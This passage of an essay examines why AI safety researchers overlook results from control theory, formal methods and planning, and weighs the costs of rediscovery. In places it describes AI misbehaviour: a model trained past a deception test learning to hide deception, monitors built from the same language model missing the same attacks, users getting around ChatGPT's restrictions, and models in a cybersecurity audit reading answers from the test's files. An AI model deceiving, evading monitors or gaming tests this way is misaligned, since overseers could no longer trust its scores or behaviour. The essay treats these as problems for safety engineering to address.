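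Aviation standards also require far greater reliability than AI developers can currently demonstrate. A typical target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be 95 percent confident of this from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A million copies of an AI agent running in parallel could finish in about four months, but the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got around ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months.

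MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, adds that testing can make matters worse. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If developers train a model until it passes a test for deception, they may teach it to hide deception better, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI smarter than people, but still finds such distinctions useful.

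Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing a component that nobody fully understands with a simple, well-verified guard. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, monitors a few temperatures, pressures and flows, and doesn't need a detailed model of the reactor core. Safety filters use the same idea. It is probably the best answer to the argument for neglect, because the guard's designer needs to understand the limits of safe operation but not the component itself.

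Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about using several systems to check each other. They warn that engineers can't simply assume the systems fail independently. If two independent monitors each miss one attack in 1,000, only one attack in a million gets past both. But two copies of one language model would probably miss many of the same attacks.

### Which results survive

The argument for neglecting the older results is strong when the goal is to prove that a general agent will behave well everywhere. It is much weaker when the agent has a limited job and people can list the outcomes to avoid. Schneider's result on monitors applies best to modern AI, because it limits what a monitor can enforce on any program, including one that nobody understands.

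| Older result | If there is no complete specification | If there is no accurate model | If there are too many states to list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programs for constrained decisions | Survive if someone can define the costs | Fail | Fail |
| Lagrange multipliers | Survive if people can label harm | Survive, because the agent can estimate costs from experience | Survive, but may miss the best policy |
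| Supervisors and shields | Survive if someone can list what to prevent | Lose their guarantee | Survive if a small model includes every relevant danger |
| Barrier functions | Survive if someone can define the unsafe states | Survive if the error has a known limit | Survive if someone can find a suitable function |
| Vacuity checks | Need at least one formal property | Can expose some of the model's errors | Fail where ordinary model checking fails |
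| Proofs about ordinary software | Survive for narrow properties, such as never crashing | Need a model of the computer, but not of the wider world | Survive, because one proof can cover all inputs |
| Schneider's limits on monitors | Survive | Survive | Survive |

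## Why results fail to move between fields

Schneider's limits on monitors hold for every AI agent, and developers could already check their agents' tests for vacuity. Few people who build agents seem to use either result. They may search for the wrong terms, follow other journals and conferences, lack the time to look, or find the older work in a form they can't use. All four probably contribute, but the evidence for some comes only from fields like ecology and medicine.

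### Different words for the same problem

A researcher looking for earlier work usually searches with their own field's terms. The search fails if the older field used different words. It also fails if the older field used the same word for something else, because the useful papers are then buried among irrelevant ones. Both problems occur between AI safety and the older fields:

| AI safety | Nearest older term | Main difference |
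| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding side effects | Dont-disturb constraint (planning) | Somebody must list what the constraint protects |
| Reward hacking | Vacuous pass (formal methods) | A vacuous pass is only one way to satisfy a specification without doing the task |
| Guardrail | Supervisor (control) | A supervisor also blocks steps that make a later failure unavoidable |
| World model | Plant model (control) | A plant model usually covers one machine or process |
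| Distributional shift | Model uncertainty (control) | Control engineers usually assume a known limit on the uncertainty |
| AI control | Control | The two share a word but usually mean different things |

None of these pairs matches exactly, so a researcher who finds the older term still has to work out what carries over.

One critic complains that alignment researchers have given "control" a new and much narrower meaning. They often use it to mean the ability to choose an AI's goals or shut it down. A control engineer takes the word to involve sensors, actuators and a loop that keeps correcting the system's effects on the world. The critic thinks the narrower meaning leads alignment researchers to overlook feedback through the physical world. Since 2023, researchers have also used "AI control" for safety measures meant to work even if a model deliberately tries to get around them.

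*Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) measured how far language separates fields, using papers from the digital library JSTOR. The researchers grouped the papers into fields by citations and counted the phrases each field used. Their measure of communication between two fields works roughly like a guessing game. Suppose a machine learning researcher uses only four phrases, and a reader from another field has to identify each one by asking yes-or-no questions. The reader asks first about the phrases most common in their own field.

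| Phrase | Share of the writer's phrases | Questions from a machine learning reader | Questions from a control reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Control law | 1/8 | 3 | 1 |

The machine learning reader needs 1.75 questions on average and the control reader needs 2.625. The efficiency of communication is the first number divided by the second, or 67 percent. In general, if *p* is a phrase's share in the writer's field and *q* its share in the reader's, the efficiency is

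Σ *p* log(1/*p*) / Σ *p* log(1/*q*).

Vilhena and colleagues found that communication between fields becomes less efficient as they get farther apart in the citation network, and that it declines faster in some areas than in others. Jargon splits the ecological sciences into many separate groups, while the social sciences are fairly well connected. But the measure can't distinguish fields that use different words for the same thing from fields that study different things. It treats "reward" and "cost" as different phrases, just as it would "reward" and "pollen", even though "reward" and "cost" are nearly translations of each other.

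*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) also studied ordinary words with special meanings, using 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. A language model guessed replacements for each word in context, and groups of replacements that tended to occur together marked separate senses. For example, the model replaced "root" with words like "crown" and "arch" in dentistry, and with "plant" and "branch" in horticulture. Biology has many words of its own, while mathematics, technology, physics and economics often give common words special senses. Outsiders can easily miss these senses because the words look familiar.

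Lucy and colleagues then looked at who cited each paper in the five years after publication. They scored each paper on how many subfields cited it, how evenly the citations were spread among them, and how much those subfields differed. In all 19 broad fields, papers with a larger share of specialized words scored lower. Papers that used more words in special senses scored lower in 13 fields, and this link was strongest in engineering. In computer science, these papers were cited more overall, though by a narrower range of subfields. Computer scientists who write mainly for colleagues therefore have little reason to change how they write.

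In *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied 21,486 articles about caves, a subject that draws researchers from several disciplines. Articles with more jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer total citations. Lucy and colleagues found that this relationship varies from field to field, so it may not hold in AI. Both studies report correlations, and a paper full of specialized terms may be cited less because its subject interests fewer people.

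Health research offers more direct evidence that inconsistent terms make papers hard to find. Health researchers have many names for "knowledge translation", which means getting research findings into practice. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* found that fewer than half of these names appeared in a large collection of articles on the subject, and only a few were more common there than in other articles. A search for most of the names would therefore return nothing useful or far too many articles.

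Computer scientists who read engineering papers may also face an unusual number of new terms. *Understanding disciplinary vocabularies* found 35.7 distinct specialized terms per paper in engineering and 8.05 in computer and information science, the highest and lowest figures among 12 disciplines. Each figure is the total number of distinct terms in a discipline divided by its number of papers. This gives small collections higher figures, because later papers repeat terms from earlier ones. But the mathematics collection was about as small as the engineering one and had only 19.1 terms per paper, so size doesn't explain the whole difference.

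Nobody seems to have measured the language gap between AI safety and the older fields, so its effect is an inference, and the cases only partly support it. AI safety researchers easily adopted constrained Markov decision processes, which share the terms "reward", "cost" and "policy" with reinforcement learning. But Achiam and colleagues missed Platt and Barr's explanation of oscillating multipliers, even though it is about neural networks and appeared in the proceedings of the first Neural Information Processing Systems conference, now one of the largest in machine learning. Unfamiliar vocabulary and an unfamiliar venue are therefore not good explanations for that omission.

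### Separate institutions

AI safety researchers built many institutions of their own. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, for example, thought an online forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review than a journal or conference.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community through its forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold the community together, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other within it. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student's degree might cover control theory or model checking, but nothing else on this path would introduce them.

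Ahmed and colleagues focused mainly on the community's moral ideas and its growing influence on technology companies and governments. They wrote for a journal issue that Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power* describes as critical of the AI industry's power over computer science. Their account shows how newcomers learn the field, but it doesn't show that this training makes them overlook older technical results.

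Almost everyone in AI safety is fairly new to the field, so what newcomers learn matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving gave over $150 million in 2025 through its team for this kind of work. If training programs left out the older fields, most of today's researchers would have to discover them on their own.

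In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some researchers in natural language processing, another neighboring field, also complain about rediscovery. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, says people in AI safety often share offices, funders and friends. This helps them find collaborators quickly, but those collaborators are unlikely to include control engineers.

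David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in machine learning venues. They told Krueger that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Another common reason is that publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

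Formal review gives somebody outside the project a chance to point out an older result. Forum posts also get comments, but *An alignment journal features and policies* calls the feedback on informal work extremely uneven, with deep expert review often limited to the most popular pieces. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical* defends peer review by noting that nearly every academic discipline has adopted it. In Navaie's pilot study, nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations at some length, though researchers can only discuss the limitations they know about.

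However, peer review didn't prevent the omissions in the four cases, and who reviews a paper probably matters more than whether anyone does. Achiam and colleagues presented constrained policy optimization at a leading machine learning conference, and both of the 2020 papers on side effects appeared at another. The reviewers presumably came from machine learning too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Weld and Etzioni, although it was only a preprint. Supervisory control and reactive synthesis had ordinary journals and conferences, but still developed largely separately for decades.

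A new journal for alignment research could help bring in older results if it recruits reviewers from planning, control and verification. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, say that peer review in alignment is fragmented, partly because some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers. They plan to pay reviewers and to start with foundational research, including formal safety proofs, which they think machine learning conferences serve poorly. The advisory board includes Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna, whose work on debate and side effects appears in the earlier cases. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

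There is direct evidence that AI safety has separate venues, training and funding, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly co-author papers with people in their own field. It is still an inference that this separation causes researchers to miss results from the older fields.

### The reputation of formal methods

Researchers may also know of an older field but think too little of it to look further. Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, worked on formal methods at Eindhoven University in the 1990s but decided against a career in the field because academics seemed too content with toy problems and industry had little demand for the work. After years in engineering, Holtman returned to formal methods because they seemed well suited to open problems in AI safety.

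In a 2021 online discussion, Holtman argued that other alignment researchers misunderstood what formal methods were for. They tended to picture a theorem prover checking millions of lines of finished code. Holtman had learned an approach associated with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which the programmer develops the program and its proof together. The next line of the proof often shows what the next line of code should be. Holtman wanted to use the mathematics to state safety properties clearly and to compare designs before anyone built them.

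Another alignment researcher with experience of formal methods disagreed, and thought that specifying alignment would be about as hard as settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The researcher also expected companies to avoid a method that delayed them by two years, and experts in the field admitted that hardly anybody paid for proofs unless they had to. Holtman answered that researchers could specify one useful safety property at a time and do the slow work now so that developers wouldn't have to do it later.

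Holtman listed more than a dozen works to show that formal methods had already helped AI safety. They cover subjects such as agents that accept being switched off, and most use decision theory or causal diagrams. None deals with temporal logic, model checking or supervisory control, so even an enthusiast for formal methods drew little on the older field's best-known results.

This exchange is direct evidence about attitudes in AI safety, but it involves only two people. Similar doubts are much older than the field. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs.

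### Too much to read and little credit for reading it

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer, specializing more narrowly and working in teams. He found that American inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in large teams.

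Newcomers to a young field like AI safety have less to learn before they can contribute, but they lose most of that advantage if they first study control theory and temporal logic. Jones's theory therefore suggests that new fields will attract people who haven't learned the old ones. Nobody appears to have tested this in AI safety.

The amount of new work is also growing. arXiv reported a rise in submissions in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). The rise covers every subject on arXiv, and no researcher needs to read most of the papers. It explains little of what researchers missed between 2016 and 2020, when arXiv received fewer papers. The growth may matter more from now on, because people who struggle to keep up with this month's papers have less time for those from 1988. The average age of references in AI papers is falling, which fits this explanation, although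 the fall has other possible explanations.

Individual papers are also getting harder to read. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* notes that papers are becoming more specialized as well as more numerous, and that the abbreviation UA has 18 meanings in medicine alone. To follow the work on constraints and shields, a reader has to learn CMDP, PPO, PID and GR(1), which come from several literatures.

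Researchers also get little credit for finding that somebody has already solved their problem. Suppose a week of searching has a 5 percent chance of turning up a result that would save ten weeks of work. The expected saving is half a week, less than the search takes. If 20 other groups could use the same result, the total expected saving is more than ten weeks, but the researcher who searches still loses time on average and may end up with a less original paper.

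Navaie says that the usual incentives in AI research favor novelty and rapid publication. MacKinlay and Riedel say that papers that don't improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark are harder to publish at machine learning conferences. These are informed opinions, and neither source measures how those incentives affect the use of older work. A paper can also be novel without introducing a new method. Stooke and colleagues could publish a small repair to the multiplier because combining it with a PID controller was new.

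### Obstacles in the older fields

Researchers in the older fields could have made their results easier to use. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper assumed complete information and a static world, and left open how to drop those assumptions. Planning researchers first took up AI safety's version of the side effects problem in 2021, five years after *Concrete Problems*. In the meantime, a machine learning researcher who read the 1994 paper would have found a good statement of the problem but a method that didn't fit a learning agent.

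A published algorithm is also much less useful without working software, and Thistle's 1995 method for supervisors apparently never had any. OpenAI released code for the multiplier methods along with the Safety Gym benchmark, so researchers could train an agent under a constraint without reading Altman's book. This may be one reason constraints spread more easily than supervisors, but no study has compared how the availability of code affected the two.

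Control researchers were also fairly slow to turn to language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bajcsy and Fisac published their plan for safety filters in 2024, and Pandya and colleagues had a trained filter in 2025. Three years is quick for control theory, but guardrails that classify text were already in common use by then, so the newer filters had to compete with an established approach.

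Holtman blames academic incentives for some of the narrowness of formal methods. Computer scientists gain little by working on problems too big for a conference paper's page limit, so their examples stay small. Machine learning researchers who ignore these examples may therefore be responding to pressures similar to those on the formal methods researchers who write them.

### Telling a barrier from a decision

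Some researchers know an older result well and reject it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the physical world. Its speaker spent much of a PhD thinking about formal verification, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the speaker's doubts, and it can't explain those of the researcher who argued with Holtman either. Better search tools or a shared journal would do little to change their minds.

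The clearest sign that researchers decided against using an older result is a written reason that fits that result. Turner and colleagues gave such a reason for not using Altman's constraints, so they decided against them. They don't mention Weld and Etzioni, so it's impossible to tell from their papers whether they had also considered dont-disturb.

What researchers do after they learn of an older result can also help show why they hadn't used it. Achiam built on Platt and Barr's analysis in 2020, which suggests that Achiam hadn't rejected it in 2017 and probably just didn't know it. Reasons that researchers give only after a critic points out an omission are weaker evidence. Few people want to redo finished work, so they have a motive to find a reason the older result doesn't apply.

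An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. Specialists would choose older results that they agree apply to particular new preprints, then randomly divide the preprints into four groups. Authors in the first group would receive no message, and those in the second would receive only a reference to the older paper. The third group would receive the reference and a translation of the result into their own terms, and the fourth would receive both of these and working code. The specialists would later check whether the authors used the result in their revised versions or next papers.

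Vocabulary would be the main barrier if, say, 2 percent of the authors who receive no message use the result, compared with 4 percent of those sent a reference and 25 percent of those sent a translation. A large increase only among authors sent code would suggest that software matters more. If a reference alone were enough, that would mean most authors had never come across the older paper. If none of the messages made much difference, the specialists would have to ask the authors why they didn't use the result, and check whether it really makes the assumptions the authors object to.

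## What missed results cost

Sending researchers translations and code would take work, so it matters how much harm comes from missing earlier results. Missing them can delay research, duplicate effort, leave researchers using weaker methods in place of better ones, and lead to failures that somebody had already explained. Nobody seems to have quantified any of these harms for AI safety.

*Delay* is the time between when a result would have been useful and when people start using it. It can be much shorter than the gap between two papers. Planning researchers published a method for avoiding side effects in 1994 and AI safety researchers took up the problem in 2016, but for most of those 22 years few people were building learning agents that needed it. To measure the delay and its effect, we would have to know when a reader of the older paper could first have built something useful from it,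 and how much was lost in each year without it.

*Repeated effort* is the time researchers spend deriving a result again, minus the time they would have needed to find, understand and adapt the older version. Interviews could supply the first figure, but the second will always be a guess. Repeated effort was probably small in the cases examined here. For example, Amodei and colleagues' warning about agents that protect the status quo was only two sentences long.

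Measuring the effect of *weaker methods* requires comparing both methods on the same tasks and counting the people who used the weaker one in the meantime. The 2019 and 2020 experiments on Lagrangian methods provide the comparison for constrained policy optimization, but they don't show how many people used the weaker method.

For *known failures*, we would need to know how many an older check would have caught and how much damage each did. For example, some models in Kouremetis's cybersecurity audit read the answers from the test's own files, which checking the test's assumptions would probably have prevented. The damage depends on what people decided based on the inflated scores, and nobody has recorded those decisions.

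### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured some of the harm from missed results, because trials of one drug for one condition test nearly the same thing and are easy to compare.

The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues did a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 aprotinin trials from 1987 to 2002, adding the trials one at a time in order of publication. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the evidence clearly showed that aprotinin cut the odds of needing a transfusion by about three-quarters. Researchers published 52 more trials after that. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, the share of earlier reports that new ones cited fell from a high of 33 percent to 10 percent among the most recent. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest study, and none cited the systematic reviews from 1994 and 1997.

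Robinson and Goodman (*A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, 2011) showed that the aprotinin case wasn't unusual. They took 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, covering 1,523 trials, and checked whether each trial report cited the trials in the same meta-analysis that were more than a year older. The median report cited 21 percent of them. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23 percent cited none and another 23 percent cited only one. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many there were. Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why researchers left trials out, and some researchers may have used earlier trials in planning without citing them.

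The harm to patients can be large. *Effect of redundant clinical trials from mainland China evaluating statins* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2021) examined trials that gave some heart patients statins and others a placebo or no treatment. Chinese guidelines had strongly recommended statins for these patients in 2007. A year or more later, 2,045 trials were still enrolling them. By comparing the treated and untreated groups, Jia and colleagues estimated that statins would have prevented 3,470 cardiac events in the untreated groups, including 559 deaths. Only 360 of the trials reported such events, so the real number may be higher.

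Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, found the same pattern for four standard heart attack treatments. They classed 775 of 983 trials in mainland China as redundant and estimated 1,091 extra deaths. None of the five American trials they found was redundant.

Many of these researchers may already have known the answer. According to the statin study, clinicians are under pressure to publish, and 99.8 percent of the trials it covers concluded that statins were beneficial and safe. Better search tools wouldn't have stopped someone who ran a trial because the result was predictable.

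In 2008 a larger trial called BART reported that patients on aprotinin were about 50 percent more likely to die than patients on the alternative drugs, and aprotinin came off the market. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, argues that the earlier trials had probably settled the drug's effect on bleeding but not its effect on deaths. Only 7 of the 51 randomized trials in one major review were designed to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference. Rosén also found that the largest of the earlier studies, which so few reports had cited, wasn't properly randomized.

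David Henry, who co-wrote that review, replied that an updated analysis found more deaths than with the other drugs, but still no more than with a placebo. He added that BART had drawn heavily on the earlier meta-analyses. Fergusson, who had shown that the trials of bleeding were redundant, was also the lead author of the BART report. So the later work worth doing came from people who knew the earlier trials well. Another small trial of bleeding would not have revealed the deaths.

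The comparison with AI safety is loose. Two aprotinin trials measure the same thing in the same units, but deciding whether a shield is the same as a supervisor takes careful translation. Repeating a trial makes a noisy estimate more precise, whereas a correct theorem needs only one proof. A redundant trial can also deny patients a treatment that works, while reinventing a penalty for a gridworld harms nobody. The comparison still shows that researchers leave out most earlier work even when it covers exactly the same subject in the same vocabulary, so missing citations in AI safety don't need a special explanation.

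### The case for rediscovery

Rediscovery also has benefits, since an independent derivation is a check on the original. If one derivation in 20 contains a serious mistake, two independent ones will both be wrong only about once in 400, provided they don't tend to go wrong in the same place. Such a check is more useful for experiments than for proofs, because a reader can usually check an old proof faster than derive a new one.

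People who don't know the standard approach may also find a more general one. Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids damage nobody has listed. If researchers had started from Weld and Etzioni's constraints, they might have spent years on better ways to list damage. But researchers who know the older work can generalize it too. Stooke and colleagues read Platt and Barr's analysis of multipliers and then added terms that the textbooks lacked.

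The most practical argument against searching older work is that reading takes time. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an older result would help with a project. If such a result exists, each eight-hour day of searching has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Finding it saves 200 hours, after subtracting the time needed to understand and adapt it. The first day of searching then saves 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 = 12 hours on average, more than the eight hours it takes. But each unsuccessful day makes it less likely that there is anything to find.

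| Day of searching | Chance that a useful result exists | Expected saving (hours) | Cost (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 12.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 26% | 10.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 22% | 8.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 18% | 7.2 | 8 |

The researcher should stop after three days, so even a sensible search would have only a 49 percent chance of finding the result if it existed. If the saving were only 100 hours, it wouldn't be worth searching at all.

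This calculation counts only the researcher's own time. In the statin trials, patients in the untreated groups suffered most of the harm. Similarly, if a missed result leaves a flaw in an AI agent that a company then sells, the agent's users suffer most of it, so a researcher who considers only their own 200 hours will stop searching too early.

### How much useful work is there to find?

The 30 percent in this example is made up, and the real figure depends on how much outside research is useful to AI safety. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer tried to estimate something close to this after noticing that a common figure for spending on AI safety left out people who worked on verification and control for other reasons.

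The post estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. It multiplied this number by guesses at the share of their work that bears on present-day safety and the share of that work that would still matter for AGI. It then assumed the remaining work was 80 percent less effective per unit than work aimed directly at AGI. Even so, the estimated academic contribution was about the same order of magnitude as the AI safety community's. That community was small at the time. The author counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time researchers.

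One commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people with other goals rarely help with its central problems. The commenter guessed that the safety community did about 70 percent of the useful work, which would imply a much larger discount. If there were ten relevant outside researchers for each one in the community, for example, each outsider would contribute about 4 percent as much as an insider, instead of 20 percent. Another commenter said that formal methods weren't useful yet because nobody could write a specification for properties like "doesn't manipulate us".

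The author later wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. That seems fair, since the conclusion depends almost entirely on the guessed percentages. The estimate also concerns how much outside work is relevant, and safety researchers may already know much of it.

### Literature search by AI

Reading habits can change. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials, each with at least one relevant review to cite. The share that cited a systematic review rose from 35.5 percent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 percent in 2020 and 2021. Trials in journals that required such citations were no more likely to include them, perhaps because the journals didn't enforce the rule. A good review lets a researcher read one paper instead of dozens, so reviews that explain control or verification results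 to AI safety researchers might help more than a rule about citations.

AI could further reduce the effort of searching. The best evidence comes from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in scattered papers over several decades, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site marked 685 of 1,105 problems as open. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and hadn't found one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that searches with OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved, and partial progress on ten more.

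Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a similar project in which Google's Gemini went through 700 problems marked as open and human experts checked the promising answers. The project settled 13 problems. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than hard.

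AI systems also rediscover earlier results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 Erdős problems that AI solved largely on its own with no comparable earlier work known, and another 24 for which people found comparable work afterward. So about 30 percent of these solutions had a precedent, and the share will rise if more old papers turn up. Volunteers now routinely look for precedents. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that after AI solved the problem, a forum user who had often traced such solutions to older papers looked for a precedent and found none.

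Bloom, a co-author of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), writes that many of the problems AI has solved were forgotten and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. The exceptions include the unit distance conjecture, which is much more prominent.

Faster searches would change when it makes sense to stop. Suppose an AI search is as good as a day of human searching but takes the researcher only half an hour, mostly to check what it finds. With the other figures unchanged, it is worth running 16 searches. Together they take eight hours and have a 97 percent chance of finding the older result if it exists.

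That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each search has an independent chance of success. If the older paper uses terms that the AI never tries, all 16 searches will miss it. Candidate papers are also harder to check in AI safety than for an Erdős problem, which has an exact statement that a paper can be checked against. "Avoid side effects" is less exact, so a researcher who found Weld and Etzioni's paper would still have to work out which of its assumptions hold. AI could help with the vocabulary by searching for "control law" and "supervisor" as well as "policy" and "guardrail", but nobody seems to have tested how well this works for AI safety.

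### Old methods in AI-written research

Language models can also add to the problem. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged sources in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. Most of the proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The experts gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if it borrowed a large part from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

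The original authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24 percent of the documents. The figure rises to 36 percent if cases where they couldn't be reached are included. One proposal renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" and otherwise followed a published method for measuring a language model's uncertainty. Reviewers in an earlier study, who were judging novelty and feasibility, hadn't noticed the overlap.

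The experts knew they were looking for copying, which may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi's main figure includes those corrections. All the topics were in language processing or closely related areas. Newer models may do better or worse.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could catch the copying. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. Given a proposal and its source together, a model recognized the match about 89 percent of the time. When the models had to find the source through a search engine for papers, Claude succeeded 51.3 percent of the time and GPT-4o 68.5 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research search tool, caught none of the 36 proposals they received. The models could usually recognize a disguised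 method but often failed to find the paper it came from, and AI safety researchers have the same difficulty with older fields.

It isn't clear whether such proposals count as rediscoveries, because the test of independence is hard to apply to them. A language model may have been trained on the earlier paper and reproduced its method without any record of the source. The person who submits the proposal may never have seen the paper. As AI produces more research, it will become harder to tell a rediscovery from a failure to give credit.

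### Paying the fields to work together

A funder can also put people from different fields on the same project, so that someone on the team already knows the older results. The largest example in this area is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set up the programme, which began in mid-2024.

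The programme originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop machine learning systems that could write the necessary models and proofs. In a November 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple says this seemed much less valuable once ordinary frontier models looked likely to gain the same abilities soon. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to software tools for modeling and verification. It also canceled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

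Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. ARIA also runs a platform where applicants can find partners in security, formal methods and AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports that a further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off of October 31, 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

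The new plan, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, draws on the older fields, using temporal logic for specifications and barrier functions as evidence that a system meets them. It also combines work on databases, proof assistants and compilers that Ammann says matured largely in isolation. This should reduce the risk that the teams overlook those results, though ARIA hasn't published a measure of whether it does. Most of the current work concerns ordinary software and hardware, where specifications are easier to write than for a general AI agent.

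The teams could also miss results from AI safety. One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. AI safety researchers have studied problems with this comparison for years. For example, if a car on a winding road would crash when its driver did nothing, spilling coffee in the car would not count as added harm, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.
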